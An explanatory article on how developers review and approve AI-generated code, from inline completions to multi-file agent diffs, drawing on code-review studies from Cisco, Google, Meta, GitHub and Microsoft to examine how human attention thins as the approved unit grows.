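# What developers approve when AI writes code, from single lines to whole pull requests

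## What approval means in programming and how its strength can be measured

AI coding assistants use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write computer code. They came into wide use in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code at the cursor that the programmer could accept by pressing a key. Later tools edit many files at once, run commands on the programmer's machine, or work unattended and return a finished change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

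Most of these tools still leave some decision to a person. The unit of approval is whatever the person accepts or rejects in one decision. It has grown from a line of code to finished changes that may be hundreds of lines long and, at some companies, to whole classes of change. A person may read a larger unit as closely as a small one, skim it, or approve it unread. Telling these cases apart requires clear terms and a way to measure attention.

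### From an edit to the shared code

In most teams, each programmer edits a private copy of the project's shared code. A tool compares the copy with the original and displays a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. A hunk is one continuous block of changed lines within a diff. Automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output, catch some faults before anyone looks at the change. The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for the shared code and includes a description and test results. A colleague reviews it by reading the diff, commenting on particular lines, and either asking for changes or approving. The merge adds the change to the shared code. If the change later breaks something, the team can revert it, or undo it. Researchers often count reverts to measure bad changes, but this misses faults that nobody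 noticed or that the team fixed another way.

Google requires code review, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how a change moves through the company's review tool, Critique. The author looks over the diff and the findings of automatic code analysers, then sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments, the author replies or revises, and the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". If a required check such as a test suite fails, the developer must explicitly override it before merging. Google's reviewers were therefore seeing the results of automatic checks well before language models wrote any of the company's code.

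### Accepting text, allowing an action, approving a merge

Programmers use the word "approve" for three decisions with quite different consequences.

When a programmer accepts suggested code, it goes into a file on their own machine. The code has not run yet, and no colleague has received it. The programmer can delete it immediately, and tests and review come later.

Approval can mean allowing an action by a coding agent, an AI system that reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Many agents show a permission prompt, a request to allow one action before the agent takes it. The person sees a command and has to work out its effects, which can include deleting files, installing software or sending data to another computer. Deleting a line of text afterwards does not undo these effects. Researchers have run an experiment on permission prompts in Claude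 Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Approving a merge changes the code that everyone else builds on and often the product that customers use. Teams traditionally rely on someone who did not write the change for this approval.

Different kinds of approval can look alike on screen. Some editors preview an agent's proposed edits as a diff, and *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) compares approving such a preview to doing a code review. The displays are much the same, but clicking "accept" in the editor only puts text into files. A team's high acceptance rate there is therefore weak evidence of how carefully it reviews code before merging. When developers approve a plan, they see no code and authorise work that does not exist yet.

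Lau and Guo, of UC San Diego, analysed 90 coding assistants (58 industry products and 32 academic prototypes) and found three eras of interface: autocomplete, chat and agents. The table lists the units of approval alongside those eras. Its last two rows go beyond the survey, which Lau and Guo carried out in mid-2025.

| Unit of approval | Period | What the person accepts or rejects |
|---|---|---|
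| Line | 2021–2022, autocomplete | Grey text at the cursor; the Tab key accepts it |
| Block | 2023–2024, chat | A passage of code from a chatbot's reply |
| Multi-file diff | 2024–2025, agents | Edits across several files in one preview |
| Command or plan | 2024–2025, agents | One action on the machine, or a list of steps before work starts |
| Pull request | 2025 onward, background agents | A finished change with its description and test results |
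| Class of changes | Most recent | A rule that lets later changes of one type merge without a fresh decision |

The dates mark when each unit became prominent. The smaller units remained available, and by 2025 Copilot and its rivals Cursor and Windsurf each offered autocomplete, chat and agents in one program.

### Review coverage

The simplest measure of oversight at the merge is review coverage, the share of merged changes with any recorded review. It was worth tracking before AI. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports Bavota and Russo's finding that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues that linked low coverage and low participation in review to defects after release in three open-source projects.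 Both results are correlations, and teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

Coverage depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues count a merged pull request as human-reviewed if a human account other than the author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. That rule works well when the author is a person. When the author is an agent, the obvious reviewer is its operator, the person who gave it the task, and it's debatable whether the operator is an independent reviewer or an author checking their own work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with public GitHub data in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the person who had invoked the agent was the only one who examined the work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Whether agents'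 work got more or less independent review than people's work depended on whether operators counted as independent reviewers.

Reviews by machines should be counted separately from reviews by humans, because automatic comments can make a pull request look well discussed when no human has taken part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined a sample of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular projects and found that 7,625 had been reviewed only by agents, 1,316 only by humans, and 4,034 by both. Those counts imply that about 61 percent had no recorded review. The study also notes that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a trace, so the share of pull requests with a recorded review can understate human review as well as overstate it.

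### Time per line, and proportional weakening

Coverage treats a glance and an hour's study alike. A finer measure is inspection time per line, meaning human reading time divided by the number of changed lines approved. If a reviewer spends time T on a unit of L lines, then

inspection time per line = T / L

Now let the unit grow k times larger while T stays fixed:

T / (kL) = (1/k) × (T / L)

Proportional weakening is the hypothesis that inspection time per line falls by the same factor as the unit of approval grows. For example, if a developer spends ten minutes reviewing a change whether it has 20 lines or 200, the time per line falls from 30 seconds to 3. The hypothesis is a useful baseline because real behaviour can depart from it in recognisable ways.

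Reviewers might take more time over bigger units. Suppose review time T is proportional to L^b, where L is the number of lines. If b = 0, total time stays the same, so time per line falls in proportion to the unit's growth. If b = 1, time per line stays the same. If b is between 0 and 1, time per line falls, but more slowly than the unit grows. A negative b would mean that reviewers take less total time over a large change than a small one, which would suggest they are giving up on large changes.

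Reviewers might also stop reading past some size. One developer quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) put the limit for a good review at 50 lines. Average time per line is misleading in such cases. Someone who reads the first 200 lines of a 1,000-line change at 9 seconds each and skips the rest averages 1.8 seconds a line, the same as someone who skims the whole change at that speed, even though no human has seen the 800 skipped lines.

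A test suite, a code analyser or a second AI model can also check the code in place of a human. Human time per line can then fall to nearly nothing while the code still gets some scrutiny. T / L, the ratio of minutes to lines, can't measure this different kind of oversight, because what matters is which faults the machine catches and which it misses.

There is little evidence on whether T is fixed in practice. *DeputyDev* (2025), a trial of an AI review assistant, found almost no correlation between the lines changed in a pull request and the time taken to review it (0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in its three groups). That suggests a fixed T, but if the recorded times included hours when the request sat waiting for someone to open it, the waiting could easily have hidden a real link between size and reading time. By contrast, according to the contributor guide for Chromium, the open-source browser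 project, review time "often increases exponentially with patch size". That is folk wisdom rather than measurement, and it too may describe days of back-and-forth more than minutes of reading.

A reviewer who receives three times as many changes has to spend three times as many hours a week on review to keep T the same for each change, or else give each one less time. More changes can therefore spread a reviewer's attention more thinly, just as larger changes can.

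### What people knew before agents

The most familiar numbers in code review come from a Cisco study that finished in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers on three continents spent ten months reviewing every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software before it entered the shared code. The review tool logged lines, person-hours and defects for 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found sharply fewer defects per thousand lines once a review went above 200 lines. The article recommends a limit of 200 lines per review, with an absolute maximum of 400, and a speed of no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, according to the article, the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". A reviewer spends about 7 seconds on each line at 500 lines an hour and under 4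 seconds at 1,000.

These limits are trusted more than the evidence warrants. SmartBear owned the tool, analysed the data and published the study, and it still presents the results as joint findings with a customer. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley examined the full chapter and reported that the defect figures come from a random sample of 300 reviews, because the tool's defect records were unreliable. Reviewers found no defects in 61 percent of that sample. The study had no control group. Its totals also give a mean of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, presumably because a few very large reviews raise the average.

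The findings also don't fit together well. Defects found per line equal defects found per hour multiplied by hours spent per line. According to Conley, the study found a roughly constant number of defects per hour whatever the size of the review, and no correlation between reading speed and size. Taken at face value, these results imply that defects per line should stay flat as reviews grow, yet the study's main finding is that they fall. Some of the fall may be arithmetic, because one defect in a ten-line review counts as 100 per thousand lines, so small reviews produce extreme values. The result on reading speed is also evidence against proportional weakening, because if speed doesn't depend on size, people must spend longer on bigger changes. But speeds varied so widely, even between reviewers of the same code, that the data can't settle the question.

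In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. SmartBear attributed this to authors catching their own mistakes as they explained the changes. Conley suspected that the explanation put the reviewer "in the passenger seat". Background agents now attach a description to every pull request, and if reviewers find few defects in those, either explanation could apply.

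Google's data covers far more changes, and the changes are much smaller. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, over 10 percent modified a single line, and about 90 percent touched fewer than ten files. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The changes were small partly because of Google's policy. *Small CLs*, Google's guide for its engineers, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a CL (changelist, Google's term for a change) and that 1,000 is usually too large. It also lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone.

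The Google study also came close to measuring T. The researchers grouped each reviewer's clicks in Critique and other tools into sessions, ending a session after ten minutes without activity, and found that developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on review. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, so dividing the two medians gives about 39 minutes per change. This estimate is crude, because the ratio of two medians is not the time spent on a median change, and big changes surely took more than their share. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 325 lines in 39 minutes, more than thirteen times the size of the median change. If that is even roughly right, Google's reviewers had time to spare, and changes could have grown a good deal before reading speed passed the Cisco limit. Proportional weakening may therefore do little harm at first and a lot later, depending on where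 a team starts. Meta has since reported that its own changes have grown.

### Why approval rates can't show that anyone looked

Most changes in the Google data received no comment beyond the approval. An approval without comments looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read the code carefully or didn't read it at all.

Approval rates have the same weakness. If 5 of 100 changes are bad, a reviewer who reads everything and catches 4 of them approves 96 percent, while one who reads nothing approves 100 percent. If only one change is bad, the careful reviewer approves 99 or 100 percent, and the two reviewers become nearly impossible to tell apart. Better code and lazier reading can therefore both raise the approval rate. Revision makes the rate even harder to interpret, because reviewers often send a faulty change back and approve it once the author has fixed it. Telling these cases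 apart requires either knowing independently which changes were bad, for instance by planting faults, or recording the reading itself.

Review coverage can hold steady while reviewers' attention drops. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source repositories linked to AI development. For pull requests without detectable AI use, human review coverage was near 80 percent in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate, and for pull requests with detectable AI use they fell to 36 percent of that baseline. Comments are only a proxy for attention, because cleaner code needs fewer of them and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would read anyway. Bodkin and colleagues do not treat a drop as proof of poor understanding, or a stable rate as proof of good understanding.

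Even review time is a limited measure of how thoroughly someone reads code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked practitioners' eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. Participants said they read the labelled code more carefully, and they did spend longer on it. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as on unlabelled code, and the study interpreted this as a sign that they read it no more thoroughly.

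## Inline completion, from one line to several

GitHub Copilot first ran on Codex, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on code. Lau and Guo report that Copilot gained over a million paying users in its first two years. Its grey suggestions at the cursor are called inline completions, or ghost text. Developers approve them while writing the surrounding code, which is close to the best time to check them.

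### One suggestion, from grey text to edited code

Suppose a developer types the first line of a Python function, `def average(numbers):`, and pauses. The editor sends part of the file to the model, and the suggestion `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` appears in grey on the next line. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the developer's options in Copilot as of August 2022. Pressing Tab turned the suggestion into ordinary code, and pressing Escape removed it. A shortcut let the developer browse up to three alternatives. Typing anything different from the suggestion also removed it, so a developer who ignored a suggestion and typed something else had rejected it.

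The developer usually has some idea of the next line before the suggestion appears. They chose the function's name and may have written a comment describing what it should do, so they can compare the suggestion with their own intention. A colleague reviewing a pull request has to work out that intention first. However, Mozannar and colleagues cite research by Barke and colleagues that distinguished an "acceleration mode", in which programmers know what to write and use Copilot to write it faster, from an "exploration mode", in which they are unsure and look to Copilot for ideas. In exploration mode, the programmer has no expected line to compare with the suggestion and has to judge unfamiliar code on its merits.

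Developers can also accept part of a suggestion. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lists a shortcut for accepting the next word and a command for accepting the next line. Microsoft (2025) added partial acceptance to Visual Studio, a separate programming environment, so that developers who wanted only part of a suggestion no longer had to accept all of it and edit it afterwards.

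### Meta's multi-line rollout

Meta built its own completion tool, CodeCompose, which at first suggested only single lines. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) describes that version, which Meta rolled out to 16,000 developers. The paper reports that they saw 4.5 million suggestions and that 8 percent of users' code came from suggestions. Meta then extended the suggestions to several lines, and *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from tens of thousands of engineers. This is a rare case of a company increasing how much code developers approve at once within one product and publishing figures on what changed.

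A single-line suggestion ended at the line break or after 25 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The multi-line version allowed 120 tokens, and the median output was 325 characters long. Displaying the longer suggestions was the first difficulty, because one line of ghost text fits in the empty space after the cursor, but several lines push the code below them down the screen. An early user complained of having to look away from the line being written to find out what had happened. Dunay and colleagues call this the "jarring" effect.

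Their solution relied on scope, meaning the block of code that contains the cursor, such as the body of a function or if-statement. Apart from a few special cases, CodeCompose showed a multi-line suggestion only when the cursor was at the end of its innermost scope. It cut the suggestion off where that scope ended, so the suggestion usually stayed within the block the developer was writing. Any existing code that the suggestion pushed down belonged to an outer block, which the developer probably wasn't working on. If the model finished the developer's function and then wrote a second one, CodeCompose removed the second. This trimming removed 54 percent of the characters the model generated.

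Multi-line suggestions were also slow. They initially took a median of two seconds to arrive, and any keystroke in the meantime cancelled them. Meta cut the median to 750 milliseconds and added a spinner so developers would know a suggestion was coming.

Multi-line suggestions made up about 16 percent of the suggestions shown but 42 percent of the characters accepted. Developers accepted about 29 percent of both kinds. These figures give a rough estimate of how much the unit grew. Dividing each kind's share of accepted characters by its share of suggestions shown gives

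(0.42 / 0.16) ÷ (0.58 / 0.84) ≈ 3.8

Since the acceptance rates were about equal, an accepted multi-line suggestion was on average nearly four times as long as an accepted single-line one. If scrutiny weakened in proportion to length, developers would have spent the same time on each kind, and so about a quarter as much time per character on the longer one. This can't be tested with Meta's data, because Dunay and colleagues tracked display, speed, acceptance and characters, but not reading time, later edits or bugs. They expected longer suggestions to demand more mental effort. The similar acceptance rates could mean that developers read the longer suggestions as carefully as the shorter ones, or that they looked at both only briefly, for the same amount of time.

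Meta calculated the 29 percent acceptance rate only from suggestions that had stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds, which leaves out many that developers typed straight past. That threshold is still far too short to show that anyone read 325 characters. Multi-line suggestions also appeared mainly at the scope endings Meta had selected for them, so equal rates don't mean that developers would have accepted longer suggestions equally often elsewhere.

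Meta measured productivity mainly by keystrokes saved, the number of accepted characters divided by the number the user typed. This ratio nearly doubled, but multi-line suggestions were only part of the reason.

| Keystrokes saved through | Before the multi-line release | After the release | After a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line suggestions | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Multi-line suggestions | 0% | 5% | 7% |
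| Both | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The release brought four of the eight points. The other four came after Meta replaced the underlying model with CodeLlama-7B, which improved both kinds of suggestion.

Engineers mostly liked multi-line suggestions, and fewer than 0.1 percent of users turned them off. The complaints that Dunay and colleagues quote are more relevant to oversight. One engineer said the first lines were often good, but the suggestion then got "a bit too ambitious" and added unwanted code. Another had trouble after accepting multi-line suggestions by accident. Meta would have logged these as ordinary acceptances, even though the engineer had not inspected the code before accepting it.

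### Checking after the Tab key

Usage logs record when a suggestion appeared and which key the developer pressed, but not what the developer was doing in between. To find out, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to spend up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Each programmer then watched a recording of their session and labelled every stretch between two logged events with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

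The programmers spent more time checking Copilot's suggestions than on any other activity. Checking took 22.4 percent of the average session, compared with 14 percent for writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3 percent.

However, they often checked the code after accepting it. One of the 12 labels, "deferring thought", was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. The programmers used this label 61 times. They accepted 34 percent of the 1,024 suggestions they saw, or about 348, so they deferred thought in roughly one acceptance in six if each label corresponds to one suggestion. They checked the code immediately after deferring thought 53.2 percent of the time. The figure doesn't show whether they checked it later in the remaining cases.

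Counting the checks programmers made after accepting a suggestion raises the mean checking time for deferred suggestions from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds, so nearly four-fifths of that time came after acceptance. Even when programmers had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it 19 percent of the time, and including those later checks raises the mean from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

Length did not explain why people deferred. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and the others 69, a difference that could easily be chance. Some programmers accepted code so that the editor would display it in colour, which is easier to read than uniform grey. Others accepted a suggestion because it was too small to judge. In one example, Copilot wrote a class for logistic regression, a statistical method, one line at a time. An early line called a function, `cost()`, that Copilot suggested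 only later, so the programmer could not tell whether the line was right until the later ones arrived. A smaller suggestion is therefore not always easier to inspect. Here, a multi-line suggestion would have given the programmer more of what they needed to decide.

Programmers later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first. This suggests that when they put off checking, their acceptance was often provisional. Accepting before checking carries little risk while the code is still in a private file and the same person is about to continue working on it, unless that person moves on and forgets to check.

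These times allow a crude comparison with code review. If 70 to 75 characters amount to about two lines, programmers spent around 3.5 seconds a line on suggestions they checked first and 7 or 8 seconds a line on deferred ones. The slower pace is about the fastest that the Cisco study's guidelines allow, and the faster one is close to the pace at which its publishers doubted that reviewers were looking at the code at all. Programmers read quickly even when suggestions were this short, though those using Copilot can reasonably go faster than reviewers because they already know what the code is for.

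The study was small, and its conditions were artificial. All the programmers came from one organisation, 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot, and nearly all worked in Python on short tasks set by the researchers. People may check more carefully when they know someone is recording them, or less carefully when the code is only an exercise. Mozannar and colleagues also did not count the faults left in the code.

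### What acceptance rate measures

Acceptance rate was the standard measure of completion tools for years. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* defines it as accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* reports that Copilot's rate was 26 percent at launch and later rose from 28.9 percent in users' first three months to nearly 34 percent in their sixth month. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at the software company ZoomInfo where developers accepted about a third of suggestions.

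Many rejections involve no judgement of the code, so turning down two suggestions out of three is weak evidence of vigilance. In Mozannar's study, programmers who were busy writing new code accepted only 7 percent of the suggestions that appeared, because they were typing and the suggestions vanished. They accepted 98 percent of suggestions while deferring thought. That figure is high almost by definition, because the label describes accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, but these acceptances still count towards the overall rate. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates it.

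The rate also depends on how often the tool shows anything. GitHub reported the results of three 2025 updates to next-edit suggestions, a newer form of completion. In the May update, the rate at which suggestions appeared fell by 18.8 percent and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2 percent. If both are relative changes, and acceptance is counted per suggestion shown, then

0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00

Developers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose because they were shown fewer that they would have rejected. By the same arithmetic, GitHub's figures for November imply about 4 percent fewer accepted suggestions, even though the acceptance rate rose by 26.5 percent. Fewer interruptions benefit developers, but the higher rate doesn't measure how carefully they read the suggestions.

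The timing of the display also affects how many suggestions developers accept. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, tested a feature that shows the beginning of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. With the same model in both groups, turning the feature off reduced the number of accepted suggestions by 10 percent but made no statistically significant difference to the amount of accepted code that developers kept.

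*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites research showing that acceptance rate correlates strongly with how productive developers feel. It is a reasonable measure of whether people find suggestions useful, but not of oversight. GitHub found it misleading even for product development. *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub, explains that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well.

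Retention is closer to the measure Mozannar and colleagues recommended, a count of accepted suggestions that survive for some time, such as ten minutes. Microsoft now checks after 30 seconds and again after five minutes. This filters out code that the developer accepted provisionally and then deleted. It can't separate code that someone checked and found correct from code that nobody looked at again, because both stay in the file. As Gong and colleagues note, longer suggestions can also raise the character count even if developers keep the same fraction of what they accept. A company that optimises for that count therefore has a reason to make its suggestions longer.

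### Completion since 2025

The Copilot of 2022 could only add text at the cursor. Next-edit suggestions can also change or delete existing code, based on what the developer has just edited. For instance, after a developer adds a parameter to a function, Copilot may suggest updating the code that calls it. GitHub launched the feature in February 2025, and by May it was on by default in VS Code, according to the release notes *April 2025 (version 1.100)* (2025).

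At first, next-edit suggestions covered only a small area around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes an extension to the whole file. A distant edit may be off screen, so a small box near the cursor shows an excerpt from one of the affected lines. The developer presses Tab to jump to the edit, reviews it in full and presses Tab again to accept it. The first Tab approves only the jump, so the excerpt needs to show just enough for the developer to decide whether to make it. In a controlled trial, the extension increased the code written through next-edit suggestions by 23 percent, but developers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Further training with penalties for unnecessary jumps lowered the rejection rate.

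In 2026 Microsoft merged the separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits into one. A single response can now contain several edits, including edits to other files. The editor stores the later ones and shows each as soon as the developer accepts the one before, which Gong and colleagues call "tab-tab-tab" behaviour. Each edit still needs its own keypress, unlike the changes behind an agent's accept-all button. But the whole sequence can now carry out one idea, such as renaming a parameter, and a developer who approved that idea at the first edit might well check the rest less carefully. Microsoft's 12 online metrics don't include the time between seeing an edit and accepting it, so they can't show whether this happens. Long sequences are probably uncommon, since responses averaged 1.4 edits in one of the team's tests.

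Completion is also no longer central, at least in some products. GitHub still called it Copilot's most widely used feature in 2025. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many people used Cursor's completion feature, Tab, as used its agents. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026 agents, some of which return finished pull requests, had twice as many users as Tab. These are counts of people, and one person can use both. An agent can write far more code per request than a completion does, so completion's share of new code has probably fallen further than its share of users.

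Microsoft's survey of developers testing the merged model in summer 2026 suggests that even some of the keenest users now use inline suggestions only occasionally. The company approached about 200 of the most active users, but only 19 said how often they used inline suggestions. Of those 19, 7 used them on fewer than three days a week.

### Faults that look right

Completions have become much more accurate. Dunay and colleagues cite an early evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues on 33 programming puzzles, in which Copilot's solutions were correct 57 percent of the time in Java and 27 percent in JavaScript. When the merged model of 2026 fills a gap in a short program, the program passes its tests 93.7 percent of the time if the gap is one line and 82.3 percent if it is several. The failure rate per suggestion is thus nearly three times as high for multi-line suggestions (17.7 percent against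 6.3). The rate per line may be no higher, since a longer suggestion has more lines that could be wrong. But a developer makes one decision per suggestion, so each decision about a multi-line suggestion is more likely to involve a fault.

Some faults are easier for developers to notice than others. In one GitHub example, the model wrote `dataet` instead of `dataset`, which the editor underlines in red. Gong and colleagues had to train their model to stop inserting correct code a line or more away from where it belonged. That code looks fine by itself, so the developer has to read the surrounding lines to see the problem.

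The fault in the one-line `average` function is harder to spot. The function matches its name and gives the right answer for any ordinary list of numbers, but it crashes if the list is empty. A developer who compares the grey text with what they had in mind will probably accept it, because most people have the ordinary case in mind. Rereading the line doesn't help unless the developer thinks of empty lists. A test with an empty list would catch the fault, and VS Code's documentation advises running the relevant tests before relying on accepted code. It also warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes from the surrounding code, in which case comparing the new line with its neighbours won't reveal the mistake.

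Developers could see the whole of an inline suggestion and often spent longer checking it than the logs indicated. Some faults got through because developers accepted the code before checking it and never returned to it, and others because the fault wasn't visible in the text they were reading. One of Mozannar's participants worried that bugs could "sneak-in and go unnoticed", especially in languages that do little automatic checking.

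## Changes across many files inside the editor

A completion appears at the cursor, where the developer is already looking. In 2024 Cursor and Copilot began to offer changes anywhere in a project. The developer describes what they want in a chat panel, and the model edits as many files as the change needs. Cursor called this feature Composer, and GitHub called it Copilot Edits. GitHub launched a preview that October that put the edits straight into the editor, so that developers could review them among the surrounding code (GitHub, 2024). Both products then added an agent mode, in which a coding agent also finds the relevant files.

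*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A developer pasted a bug report into Cursor. The agent searched the code, gave its diagnosis and tried to fix the problem. After another prompt, it wrote and ran a test. The developer then read the diff, noticed that the agent had wrongly changed a function call, rejected that hunk and went on to the other five.

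### Keep, undo and restore

VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the editor lists the files Copilot's agent changed and highlights the edits in each. The developer can press "Keep" or "Undo" for a single hunk, a file, or all the changes at once. Visual Studio offers the same three levels, along with a button that collapses every file to its name for a quick overview. A developer could therefore accept the whole change after seeing only a list of files.

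VS Code saves the edits to the files immediately, but by default they stay pending until the developer decides whether to keep them. VS Code can accept them automatically after a delay, but its *AI settings reference* gives the default delay as zero, which turns this off. GitHub (2025) adopted the names "Keep" and "Undo" in March of that year to make it clearer that Copilot Edits has already applied and saved the changes. For sensitive files, such as those that hold environment settings, VS Code instead shows the diff and asks for approval before applying it.

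A developer who presses neither button therefore still has the agent's code. Staging the files (selecting them for the next entry in the project's history) also keeps the edits automatically. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a thread on the forum for Google's Antigravity editor, ivan_terrible asked how accepting a change differed from ignoring it, since the code was already there. The reply described accepting as integrating the diff into the file, which doesn't really answer the question.

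Cursor has moved towards having developers approve more changes at once. In 2025, it prompted them to review all the changes when the agent finished, and they could accept or reject each file from a floating bar. By 2026, a newer window had them review the whole session by default, according to a reply in *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a thread on Cursor's forum. With the Auto-Run setting on, the agent writes everything to disk and shows a summary at the end. With it off, the agent should ask before applying changes. The reply linked to another thread about the same complaint, which had 386 likes. VS Code has made a similar change for some agents. In sessions that use Claude or OpenAI's Codex, and in cloud sessions, developers compare diffs and have no pending edits to keep or undo.

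Developers can also restore a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the files at one point in the conversation. This undoes every file change made since. VS Code's *Revert changes with checkpoints and editing requests* describes a second method, in which the developer rewrites an earlier request. The editor then reverts the changes from that request and all later ones, and sends the new wording to the model.

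According to VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, no change is permanent until the developer approves it, but this is true only of edits the editor tracks. The editor's list of changes omits anything the agent did through terminal commands or scripts, so developers have to look for those changes separately. One of Kumar's participants had to abandon a task after the agent ran a long series of commands and corrupted the working environment.

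### Attention from the first file to the last

Developers using an agent may first see its code as a finished diff, as a code reviewer does, whereas those using completion see the code grow a line or two at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. One had struggled to change a font size and called their understanding of the agent's code "very surface level" because they hadn't written it. Others said they had to review the whole change again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something elsewhere.

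The developer is now in something like a reviewer's position, so research on code review is relevant. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects files further down the list. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. But the files that come first alphabetically might simply give reviewers more to comment on, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

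The researchers asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and for about half the participants they swapped the two files by renaming them. One bug was in a function that set discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other bug was a missing `break`, the instruction that stops Java from continuing into the next case in a list of alternatives.

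| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount bug, moving the file from first to last cut the odds of finding it by 64 percent:

(18 / 32) ÷ (34 / 22) ≈ 0.36

The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. Some reviewers check for a `break` out of habit, without following the rest of the code, but they can find the discount bug only by comparing the code with its documentation. If so, as reviewers' attention fades, they first miss the bugs that take understanding to find.

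The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. The five files together had fewer than 300 lines, which is within the 200 to 400 that the Cisco study's publishers recommended, so file order can matter even when a change isn't unusually large. Reviewers also seem unaware of this effect, since about 73 percent of the participants said the position of the discount bug had made no difference to them.

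Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked at the number of files as well as their order, using 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent. Over ten additional files, that compounds to

0.913^10 ≈ 0.40

When a change grows sixfold, from 2 files to 12, the odds of a comment on each file fall by a factor of about 2.5. To the extent that comments track attention, each file gets less of it, but attention per file falls more slowly than the number of files grows. The calculation assumes that every extra file has the same effect, so it is only a rough guide, and a poor one for very large changes.

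The evidence that uneven attention lets more bugs through is weaker. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7 percent of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth position. Their test for a bug was loose, since they counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file, and more than half of all the files qualified.

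Fregnan's and Rahman's data come from code review. Unlike a reviewer, a developer using an agent knows what they asked for, but they may still start at the top of the list of files and tire before the end.

### A fault outside the diff

Review is also harder when related edits are in different files, because the reviewer may have to remember a function in one file while reading the code that calls it in another. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding defects spread across several parts of the code. Working memory mattered much less for other kinds of defect. Review is harder still when a relevant file isn't in the diff.

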